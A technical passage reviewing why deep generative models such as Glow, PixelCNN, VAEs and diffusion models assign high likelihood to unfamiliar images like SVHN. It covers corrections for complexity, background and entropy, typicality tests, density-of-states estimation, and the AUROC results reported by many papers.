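The log-likelihood gap between SVHN house numbers and new CIFAR-10 photographs is about 1.1 bits per dimension. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, and the model's density at a typical house number is around $2^{3300}$ times its density at a typical new photograph. The model does assign low likelihood to random noise, but it assigns the highest likelihood to a blank image.

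PixelCNN and the VAE also failed on both pairs of datasets. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, gave higher likelihood to SVHN than to the faces. Another, trained on ImageNet, a much more varied set of photographs, gave higher likelihood to SVHN than to ImageNet, and slightly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100.

Reversing the detector's sign would not fix this, because the effect disappears when the two datasets are swapped. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihood than house numbers, as Bishop would have expected.

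Several obvious explanations turned out to be wrong. A few odd images can't be responsible, because the whole distribution of SVHN scores is higher than that of CIFAR-10. The gap was there throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped, and averaging five separately trained models left it almost unchanged. The volume term seemed a likely cause because the Gaussian term alone ranked SVHN slightly below CIFAR-10, but SVHN still scored higher in a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image.

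The result is odd because a model trained on CIFAR-10 never produces house numbers when someone samples from it. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) stress this point in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. They also found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave its own samples notably lower likelihood than MNIST digits, which it never generates.

In the 2018 experiments, a Glow model trained on SVHN used 2.057 bits per dimension to encode new images of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 model used only about 0.33 bits more, though it had never trained on house numbers. This suggests that house numbers are easy to predict for almost any model that has learned what images are like.

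### Similar mean, smaller variance

Nalisnick and colleagues derived a rough condition for when unfamiliar data will score higher. Let $p^*$ be the training distribution and $q$ the unfamiliar one. Near some point $x_0$, a smooth log-density is approximately a constant plus a slope plus a curve:

$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^\top (x - x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_0)^\top H (x-x_0).$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at $x_0$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Averaging this over $q$, averaging it again over $p^*$ and subtracting makes the constant cancel:

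$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p] \approx g^\top(\mu_q - \mu_{p^*}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left[H(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right].$$

The $\mu$ are the means, and the $\Sigma$ measure the spread around $x_0$. If both datasets have their mean at $x_0$, the slope term disappears. When $H$ is diagonal, the trace multiplies the curvature along each dimension by the difference in variance and adds the results. A log-density curves downwards around a peak, so the diagonal entries of $H$ are negative there. If the unfamiliar data has the smaller variance, the product is positive and the unfamiliar data scores higher.

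A model can give unfamiliar data higher likelihood even when it has learned the training distribution exactly. Suppose each coordinate of the training data is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unfamiliar data has mean 0 and variance 0.25. The model's average log-density per coordinate is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi$ minus half the variance of the data, which is −1.419 for the training data and −1.044 for the unfamiliar data. The gap of 0.375 matches the formula, $\tfrac{1}{2}\times(-1)\times(0.25-1)$, and over 3,072 coordinates it grows to 1,152, a factor of $e^{1152}$ in density. Unfamiliar data with the same variance but a mean of 0.8 on every coordinate would still score higher than the training data, because $0.8^2 + 0.25$ is less than 1.

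The example also reproduces the one-way pattern. A model fitted to the narrow data gives that data an average log-likelihood of −0.726 per coordinate and gives the wide data −2.226, so in this direction low likelihood correctly identifies the data unlike the training set.

For the constant-volume Glow, the researchers could fill in the formula with measured variances. Summed over all pixels, the variances of the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The predicted gap is

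$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian for $z$ and the $\alpha$ depend on the network's weights. Squares can't be negative, so SVHN should win whatever the weights are, which fits the failure of early stopping and averaging. The formula also predicts that reducing an image's contrast will raise its likelihood. The researchers moved pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both datasets went up.

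They call the approximation crude. It holds only near $x_0$ and assumes that the two datasets have equal means, which is roughly true. The calculation with measured variances covers only the constant-volume model, whereas ordinary Glow has a volume term that varies from image to image.

### Simple images and plain backgrounds

Low variance is one way an image can be simple. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, looked at simplicity more generally. They scored a dozen datasets with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Flat colours got the highest likelihoods, followed by black-and-white characters and digits, while traffic signs and random noise got the lowest. In a controlled test, they averaged neighbouring pixels of noise images in larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour,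 and the likelihood rose at every step.

The size of the image file after lossless compression served as the measure of complexity. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the likelihood was below −0.9. A detector that used only file size would have performed about the same as one that used the likelihood.

Their correction subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$, also in bits per dimension:

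$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D} - L(x).$$

Suppose the model needs 2.4 bits to encode a house number and the compressor needs 1.8, while for a photograph the model needs 3.5 and the compressor 4.5. Subtracting the compressor's figure from the model's gives the house number a score of 0.6 and the photograph a score of −1.0. A high score means that a general-purpose compressor does nearly as well as the trained model or better, so what the model learned in training is of little use on that image. With Glow, the AUROC for SVHN rose from 0.083 to 0.950. For CIFAR-100, which differs from CIFAR-10 only in which objects appear, it rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow and from 0.526 to 0.535 with an autoregressive model. The correction works best when the unfamiliar images look obviously different from the training images, but developers need it least in those cases.

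Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blame the background. In an autoregressive model of FashionMNIST, most of the likelihood comes from black pixels around the clothes, which are easy to predict. Digits have more black around them, and the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-likelihood. The remedy is to train a second model on copies of the training data in which random changes have destroyed the objects, and to score each input by

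$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)},$$

where $p_\theta$ is the ordinary model and $p_{\theta_0}$ the background model. If both predict the black border equally well, it cancels, and the score depends on the garment or digit.

This raised the AUROC from about 0.09 to 0.99 for MNIST and from 0.095 to 0.93 for SVHN. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model on DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria known before 2011 and used it to detect fragments from classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood again followed a background statistic, the share of the letters G and C. The ratio raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755. At a threshold that caught 80% of fragments from the new classes, the detector also flagged 47% of fragments from the familiar ones.

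The method requires choosing how much to corrupt the copies, and Ren and colleagues tuned this amount on other unfamiliar data. For text, they suggest that common function words serve as the background.

### What the network learns instead of content

Simplicity explains which images get high likelihood, but not why training on photographs doesn't lower the likelihood of house numbers. A density has to add up to one, so raising it on photographs must lower it somewhere. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) argue in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that the training objective doesn't determine where. They prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, another density matches the first on every training image and is as high as we like on the unfamiliar ones. The second density takes the extra probability from the gaps between training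 images. Both densities have the same training loss, so the network's architecture and training procedure determine which one we get.

In the flows studied, the architecture favours local detail. Each layer leaves part of the image unchanged and uses it to predict the rest, and the likelihood is high when the prediction is good. In the standard design, the two parts alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so each predicted pixel is next to unchanged ones. A flow trained on images of clothing can learn that a pixel surrounded by black is probably black, and this rule works just as well on images of digits.

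In one experiment, each layer of a flow predicted a hidden half of the image from the other half. The first layer predicted badly, but later layers reconstructed both halves almost perfectly, even for digits the flow had never trained on. They could do this because the first layer had encoded information about one half in the other, and later layers decoded it. Restricting how much information could pass through each layer made this encoding harder. With that change, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave MNIST lower likelihood than FashionMNIST, but a flow trained on CelebA still gave SVHN slightly higher likelihood than faces.

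The same flows have enough capacity to separate two datasets, and do so easily when the training explicitly lowers the likelihood of one of them. The inputs matter more. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted flows to image embeddings from a network trained to recognise objects. Flows trained on embeddings of faces or house numbers then had AUROCs close to 1. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.73, which is far better than on pixels but still too low for reliable detection. The embeddings had 1,792 dimensions, more than half as many as the images, so a drop in dimension can't explain the improvement.

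*Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) examines a different design choice, the simple distribution that a flow or VAE starts from. A standard Gaussian forms a single cluster, but a dataset of trousers and sneakers forms at least two. A continuous function that turns one cluster into two leaves a region of fairly high density between them, where unfamiliar inputs can fall. In a two-dimensional toy problem, points between two clusters had an average log-likelihood of −4.87, close to the −3.25 of the real data. Starting from two clusters instead lowered the average for those in-between points to −40.11.

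For real images, the researchers trained on only the trousers and sneakers of FashionMNIST. Starting from two blobs raised the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits from 1,648 to 2,822 in a VAE and from 1,372 to 2,680 in Glow, so the digits became much less likely. But the method requires someone to sort the training data into clusters beforehand, and the researchers used small subsets because the full datasets would need many clusters. Their control experiment also counts against the bridge as the main cause. When they trained on one class with one blob, there was nothing to bridge, but the digits still received high likelihood.

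### Entropy and tiny volumes

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log-likelihood of any dataset $Q$ under a model $P_\theta$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta) - \mathbb{H}[Q].$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the model fits $Q$, which is what a detector should respond to. The entropy $\mathbb{H}[Q]$ measures how unpredictable $Q$ is and does not depend on the model. In the Gaussian example, the narrow data has a divergence of 0.318 and an entropy of 0.726 per coordinate, for a total of 1.044. The training data has a divergence of zero and an entropy of 1.419, so the model gives the narrow data a higher average log-likelihood even though it fits that data worse.

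This also explains why dividing by a second model's likelihood helps. The entropy of the incoming data appears in both log-likelihoods and cancels, leaving a difference between two divergences. Complexity, background pixels and low variance seem to be different measures of much the same thing. Both corrections above are likelihood ratios, one with a compressor in the denominator and the other with a background model.

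Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, and they point out a difficulty with their explanation. If no house number could ever occur among the photographs, a perfect model of the photographs would give house numbers a density of zero. The divergence would then be infinite, and no difference in entropy could make up for it. Since real models give house numbers high density, poor fit must be at least part of the explanation. If a little random noise makes every image possible, the two distributions overlap and the divergence is finite. But it is still enormous if the noise is tiny compared with the distance between the two kinds of image, so poor fit probably still plays a part.

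Kamkari and colleagues explain how a model can assign high likelihood to images of house numbers yet never generate one. Probability is density times volume, so a region can have a very high density and almost no probability if its volume is small enough. They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The first is wide in two directions and holds nearly all the probability, while the second is wide in only one and holds the remaining share $\delta$. If the standard deviation is 1 in the wide directions and $10^{-8}$ in the thin ones, and $\delta$ is one in a million, then the density at the centre of the second Gaussian is about 100 times higher than at the centre of the first, although only one sample in a million comes from the second.

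Images have thousands of dimensions, so a much less extreme difference can produce the same effect. Suppose house numbers vary half as much as photographs in each of 100 directions. That alone multiplies the peak density by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The model could give house numbers a total probability of $10^{-20}$, so that nobody would ever sample one, and still assign them ten billion times the density of photographs. This argument works only for data that is simpler than the training data. Data that varies in more directions fills a larger volume, so if the model gave it a high density, the model would often generate it.

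Their detector therefore uses two thresholds. It flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its local intrinsic dimension is low, meaning that one can move in only a few directions and stay in the high-density region. For a flow, they estimate this dimension by counting the directions in which the map from $z$ to the image stretches by more than a set amount. They also ran earlier corrections on the same trained flow, which is a fairer comparison than using figures from separate papers. The AUROCs are below, with the training set named first.

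| Score | FashionMNIST, MNIST | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Complexity correction (Serrà and colleagues) | 0.939 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Likelihood ratio (Ren and colleagues) | 0.666 | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| Two thresholds (Kamkari and colleagues) | 0.951 | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |

Raw likelihood works when the training data is the simpler set, but the last column shows that both older corrections make it perform worse there. Most earlier papers missed this because researchers tended to leave out such easy cases. The likelihood ratio also does far worse on this flow than on the autoregressive model for which Ren and colleagues designed it.

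The two-threshold method avoids that damage, but its figures somewhat overstate how well it would work in practice. They are based on the best possible pair of thresholds for each false positive rate, and a developer without unfamiliar images to test on wouldn't know which pair that was. On CelebA, even the best pairs reach only 0.655.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density model would not tell us which inputs are anomalous, because density depends on how we choose to represent the inputs. The explanations above all treat high density on unfamiliar data as a fault to fix.

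Suppose 20% of the invoices are spread evenly between \$10 and \$20, and 80% evenly between \$100 and \$1,100. The density is 0.02 per dollar in the low range and 0.0008 in the high range, so a \$15 invoice lies in a region 25 times as dense as a \$1,000 one. If we record the logarithm of each amount instead, we convert density per dollar to density per unit of $\log_{10}$ by multiplying it by the amount and by 2.303. The density is then 0.69 at the \$15 invoice and 1.84 at the \$1,000 one. The order has reversed, although the invoices are the same and no information has been lost.

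In general, an invertible change of coordinates $f$ divides the density by the local stretching:

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

If we replace each invoice by its percentile, the density becomes exactly 1 everywhere and no invoice stands out. Le Lan and Dinh prove that we can give each point almost any density we like by changing the coordinates in a single dimension. They also prove that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. Learning a representation with a well-behaved distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, therefore doesn't solve the problem.

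In one of their examples, which uses ordinary pixel values, nearly all the pixels in an image are close to black and about one in a thousand is white. A person would notice the white pixels at once. But the near-black pixels are spread over a range of colours a thousand times larger in volume, so the two groups have equal density, and a density detector flags only a particular shade of dark grey. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an even simpler example, where a change of coordinates makes a density-based search fail to find points from one Gaussian among points from another.

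Le Lan and Dinh accept the objection that people don't pick coordinates to fool a detector, but reply that they don't pick them to help it either. Pixel values depend on how engineers tuned a camera and how someone later shrank the picture. Some coordinates may still work much better than others in practice, as the embedding results of Kirichenko and colleagues suggest. But the theorem implies that a density score depends on a judgement about which differences matter, made by whoever chose the representation. A defender of the density hypothesis who wants to measure distance "in the right space" has to supply that judgement.

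Density ratios avoid this problem because a change of coordinates divides the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. An invoice has the same ratio whether its amount is expressed in dollars, logarithms or percentiles. But a ratio needs a second distribution. The bound on the failure rate uses the distribution of data in actual use. Bishop's alarm must work in advance, so its second distribution has to be a guess about what the anomalies will be like.

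Text is a partial exception. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, not densities to points, so stretching doesn't affect them. Le Lan and Dinh note that other arbitrary choices remain, such as how to split text into tokens. The argument applies in full once text is represented as a point in an embedding space.

### Do diffusion models have the same problem?

The 2018 experiments used older models. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. Treating the whole process as a flow makes it possible to compute a likelihood. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity strongly affects this likelihood, as in the older models. Kamkari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.064 for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested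 on SVHN, almost the same as for their flow. The diffusion model did much better on some other pairs. When it was trained on FashionMNIST and tested on handwritten characters from many alphabets, its AUROC was 0.952, compared with 0.085 for the flow.

Generative models now produce much better images, but their density estimates have not improved much. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes a search for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest likelihood, which found blurry pictures and cartoons even though the training data contained no cartoons. *Devil is in the Details* (2025) reports the same tendency among ordinary samples, with smoother, less detailed images tending to have higher density.

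Flows still fail as well. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) again finds that models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA assign higher likelihood to SVHN than to their training data. Kim and Yoon (2026) test the entropy explanation directly in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. They added random noise to only the SVHN images, which raises their entropy, and the AUROC rose from very low values to almost 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01.

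In practice, we don't know in advance which images are unfamiliar, so Kim and Yoon add more noise to images that are less similar to the training data. They compare each image's embedding with stored embeddings of the training images and take the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$, which is 1 for a perfect match. The noise has standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed setting. An image with $\lambda = 0.6$ therefore gets noise with eight times the standard deviation of the noise added to an image with $\lambda = 0.95$. Scoring the noisy images with the flow restored the expected order on ten pairs of datasets.

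The detector worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, without the image. This strongly supports the entropy explanation and considerably weakens the case for likelihood as a measure of familiarity. In the noise-only version, all of the detector's information about the image comes from the embedding comparison, and the flow only measures how much noise was added.

Likelihood works better when the density model is fitted to embeddings. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, fitted diffusion models to the representations of pretrained encoders and matched the best existing detectors. They conclude that the failures come from properties of image space, not from an inherent flaw in likelihood. This agrees with the earlier flow experiments on embeddings. It also agrees with Le Lan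 and Dinh, since the encoder determines which differences matter.

The problem remains open on raw images. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still starts from this failure, and criticizes the usual corrections for reducing everything a model has learned to one or a few numbers. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) also calls likelihood-based detection surprisingly brittle. It uses a test from *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), which flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low.

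## Does testing for typicality repair the failure of raw likelihood?

Testing for typicality only partly repairs the failure. The test flags unusually high likelihood as well as low, so it can catch images of house numbers when a model trained on photographs assigns them too high a likelihood. It misses unfamiliar data whose likelihood is about average. It also works best on batches of inputs, whereas a safeguard for a language model usually has to check one prompt at a time.

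### The typical set

The entropy of a distribution, $\mathbb{H}[p]$, is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over its own samples. A sequence of $N$ inputs is in the typical set if its average is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the entropy:

$$\left|-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n) - \mathbb{H}[p]\right| \le \epsilon.$$

If the inputs are independent samples from $p$ and $N$ is large enough, the sequence is in the typical set with probability above $1-\epsilon$. But the most probable sequence is often outside the set. If a coin comes up heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only about $3 \times 10^{-13}$, and the number of heads is almost always close to 75.

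The definition is about sequences, but a single image already contains thousands of numbers, so researchers often apply it with $N = 1$. Take a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, as many as a CIFAR image has. Its log-density is

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\ln 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2.$$

The squared distance from the mean averages $d$, so samples lie about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55, standard deviations from the mean. Hardly any are closer than 53 or farther than 58. The log-density at the mean is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood under the natural logarithm), while the log-density of samples has a standard deviation of only 39 nats. The distribution therefore almost never produces samples near the mean, where its density is highest.

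The Gaussian in the earlier example almost never generates points like the narrow data because they occupy so little volume, which is also why a flow never generates house numbers. The narrow data lies at about half the usual distance from the mean, where the density is $e^{1152}$ times higher. But halving a region's width in all 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by $2^{3072}$, or about $e^{2129}$, which far outweighs the gain in density. A two-sided test flags the narrow data because its likelihood is unusually high, whereas a test for low likelihood alone misses it.

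### The 2019 test

Nalisnick and colleagues suspected in 2019 that deep generative models behave like this Gaussian, since a model trained on photographs gives house numbers high likelihood but never generates them. Nobody can work out a neural network's typical set exactly, so their test estimates it from data:

1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training images. This is the entropy estimate, $\hat{\mathbb{H}}$.
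2. Draw many batches of $M$ images, with replacement, from held-out images of the same kind. The researchers drew 50.
3. For each batch, compute the absolute difference between its average negative log-likelihood and $\hat{\mathbb{H}}$.
4. Set the threshold at a high quantile of these differences, here the 99th percentile.
5. After deployment, flag a new batch if its difference exceeds the threshold.

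A model usually fits its training images slightly better than new ones, so a threshold set without held-out images could be too strict for new images of the same kind.

The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged. NotMNIST consists of letters in many typefaces.

| Model and training set | Unfamiliar set | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
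| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate was about 1%, so the test does repair the best-known failure when applied to batches of ten house-number images. It does much worse on CIFAR-100, where it flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each.

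Results for NotMNIST depend almost entirely on the model. With the VAE, the test detects the letters in batches of two, but PixelCNN gives them nearly the same range of likelihoods as clothing. The training data also matters, because varied data has higher entropy and a larger typical set, so other data is more likely to fall inside it. This may be why the test misses most small batches from CIFAR-10 when the model is trained on ImageNet.

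Glow trained on CelebA was the hardest case. The CIFAR images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than new faces did, so no threshold could reliably flag the CIFAR images without also flagging the faces.

The same thing can happen with a perfect model. Suppose the training data is the standard Gaussian above, and the unfamiliar data has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6 on every coordinate. Its squared values average $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, as in the training data, so its average log-likelihood is the same. But its log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 30 nats instead of 39, so unfamiliar inputs tend to be closer to that average than familiar ones. On single inputs the typicality test has an AUROC of about 0.42, which is worse than guessing, even though averaging an input's coordinates would show which kind it was.

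Two further results suggest that the Gaussian picture doesn't fully explain why the test works. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried a more literal version of the test, which uses the flow to turn each image into supposedly Gaussian numbers and measures how far these lie from the shell at distance $\sqrt{d}$. It flagged only 35% of SVHN batches of 25 when Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, and no MNIST batches when Glow was trained on FashionMNIST.

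The test's success also depends on how entropy is estimated. A model's typical set is defined by what the model generates, so the natural estimate is the average negative log-likelihood of its own samples. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the test caught every NotMNIST batch of 25 when it used the average over the training data, but missed them all when it used the average over the model's samples. So the test seems to work mainly by comparing new likelihoods with those of the training data, and less by locating the region the model samples from.

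### Batches and single prompts

Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a bound that shows why batches help. If $p$ is the true distribution, $q$ the fitted model and $s$ the number of inputs in a batch, the probability that a familiar batch falls outside the margin $\epsilon$ satisfies

$$P(\text{outside}) \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)^2 + \frac{1}{s}\mathrm{Var}_p[\log q(X)]}{\epsilon^2}.$$

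The first term measures how badly the model fits, and the second measures how much the log-likelihood varies between familiar inputs. Averaging over a batch of 25 inputs divides the variance by 25, so if the model fits well, the margin can be five times narrower. The margin has to be wide for a single input, so more of the unfamiliar inputs fall within it.

Suppose unfamiliar inputs have the same spread of log-likelihoods as familiar ones but average 1.5 standard deviations higher. At a false positive rate of 1%, a test on single inputs catches 14% of the unfamiliar ones, while a test on batches of ten catches 98% of batches made up entirely of unfamiliar inputs. If only one input in the batch is unfamiliar, the test flags it about 2% of the time, compared with 1% for a batch of only familiar inputs.

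This is a serious limitation for the bookkeeping model. An email that makes a lie profitable arrives among hundreds of ordinary ones, and testing them as a batch would hide it. Batches are better suited to questions that can be answered over time, such as whether a new customer's requests as a whole look like the training data.

Morningstar and colleagues also measured how well the typicality test works on single images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, switching from raw likelihood to the typicality test raised the AUROC for detecting SVHN from 0.064 to 0.870, but lowered it for CelebA from 0.914 to 0.848. The CelebA faces mostly had low likelihood under this model, so a one-sided threshold detected them better.

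The two-sided test has a similar drawback on data tables, where unfamiliar rows rarely get unusually high likelihood. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) reports that the two-sided test did worse than plain likelihood on every aggregate measure. A developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar data will look like can't tell in advance which of the two to use.

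### Typicality or estimation error?

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that the models assign the wrong density to unfamiliar images. According to the typical-set explanation, images of house numbers have high density under the true distribution of photographs, so they could in principle turn up among the photographs. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible, though they admit that nobody can test it.

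Overlap between two kinds of image would also mean that no detector could separate them perfectly, and that a worse model of the photographs could be a better detector. To demonstrate this, the researchers treated a published Glow model as the true distribution and trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the original, but it detected celebrity faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

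Their other objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. For the biased coin, it excludes the sequence of 100 heads. If we replace one of the set's sequences with 75 heads by the sequence of 100 heads, the new set has the same size and holds slightly more probability, because 100 heads is $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, times as probable as the sequence it replaced. If we trust the typical set because it is small and holds nearly all the probability, we should prefer the new one.

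Repeating the swap leads back to raw likelihood. The smallest set that holds a given share of the probability consists of the inputs with the highest density, and checking whether an input belongs to that set is Bishop's original rule. Unlike other small sets, the typical set contains only inputs that are about equally probable, but Zhang and colleagues reply that detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't require this property.

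They also show that a small error in a model is enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose there are a million possible photographs, all equally likely, and 10,000 possible images of house numbers, which never occur. A model wrongly assigns slightly more than 1% of its probability to the house numbers, spread evenly, and the rest evenly to the photographs. Each photograph then has a probability of just under $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ and each house number just over $10^{-6}$, so every house number scores higher than every photograph. The average negative log-likelihood of the photographs rises only from 13.816 to 13.826 nats. With 100 possible house numbers, the same reversal takes about 0.01% of the probability. Such a model would do very well on the usual measures and would rarely generate a house number.

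If that is what happens, typicality tests correct a bias in the model. Images of house numbers get likelihoods that are too high, so the tests can detect them by how far those likelihoods are from the training average.

Defenders of typicality draw the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) proposes another outlier test based on the mismatch between typical and high-density regions, and argues that the test's success suggests the model is not necessarily at fault when likelihood-based detection fails. But the test could succeed whether or not the model is at fault. The Gaussian example is a better argument, because there the model is exact and likelihood still ranks the wrong data higher. Estimation error therefore can't be the only reason likelihood fails, though it may still be the main reason it fails on photographs,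 depending on how closely real images resemble a high-dimensional Gaussian.

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a network to estimate the log-probability of small ImageNet photographs. Two networks trained on separate parts of the data gave nearly identical values for each image, which suggests that the estimates don't depend much on the particular training images. The values covered a broad range, with dense textures at the low end and sparse images at the high end, instead of concentrating around an average as they do for a Gaussian.

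A two-sided test will therefore flag many plain but familiar photographs. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by how atypical they were under a model trained on CIFAR-10, and simple CIFAR-10 images dominated the top of the list.

Zhang and colleagues seem to have the better explanation for photographs, but researchers haven't agreed on it. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) still attributes the high likelihood of unfamiliar data to the typical set. *SCOPED* (2025) applies the typical-set idea to diffusion models and single inputs, with a threshold calibrated on familiar data.

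### Combining several statistics

Typicality tests can also use quantities other than likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues thought the overlap between CelebA and CIFAR likelihoods revealed a fundamental limitation of likelihoods. Morningstar and colleagues point out that two very different images can have the same log-likelihood under Glow if their Gaussian and volume terms have the same sum. For example, if the terms are 60 and 40 for a face but 40 and 60 for a truck, both images score 100. Plotting the two terms separately made it easy to tell CIFAR-10 images from faces.

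Their method, density-of-states estimation (DoSE), borrows its name from physics, where the density of states counts how many configurations of a system share a given value, such as an energy. It first computes several statistics $T_k$ for every training image. For Glow these are the log-likelihood and its two terms, and for a VAE there are five. A smooth curve $\hat q_k$ fitted to each statistic then records how common each value is. The score of a new image is

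$$S(x) = \sum_k \log \hat q_k\big(T_k(x)\big),$$

and a low score means that at least some of its values were rare in training. The developer chooses how many held-out familiar images the detector may reject and sets the threshold accordingly. A variant replaces the separate curves with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training values of all the statistics together.

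Bomatter and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with flow-matching models, a newer kind of flow that gradually turns noise into images. The table gives AUROCs for single images from both studies, with the training set named first.

| Image sets | Typicality, 2020 | DoSE, 2020 | Typicality, 2026 | DoSE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.790 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.421 | 0.432 |
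| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.688 | 0.717 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.954 | 0.984 |

In the original study, DoSE corrected most of the typicality test's failures. With newer models, most of that advantage disappears, and both methods do worse than guessing when a model trained on CIFAR-10 is used to tell faces from its training data. Typicality does badly there because, as in the Gaussian example, the likelihoods of the two sets overlap and those of the faces are more tightly bunched.

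Image preparation may account for part of the difference on faces. CelebA images are larger than CIFAR-10 images, and enlarging the CIFAR-10 images to match makes them blurry, which a detector can easily pick up. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the faces instead. They cite a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on this pair fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers also shrank the faces rather than enlarging the CIFAR-10 images.

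Even the 2020 version of DoSE performed poorly on subtler changes, with an AUROC of 0.569 for CIFAR-100 and 0.533 for upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs.

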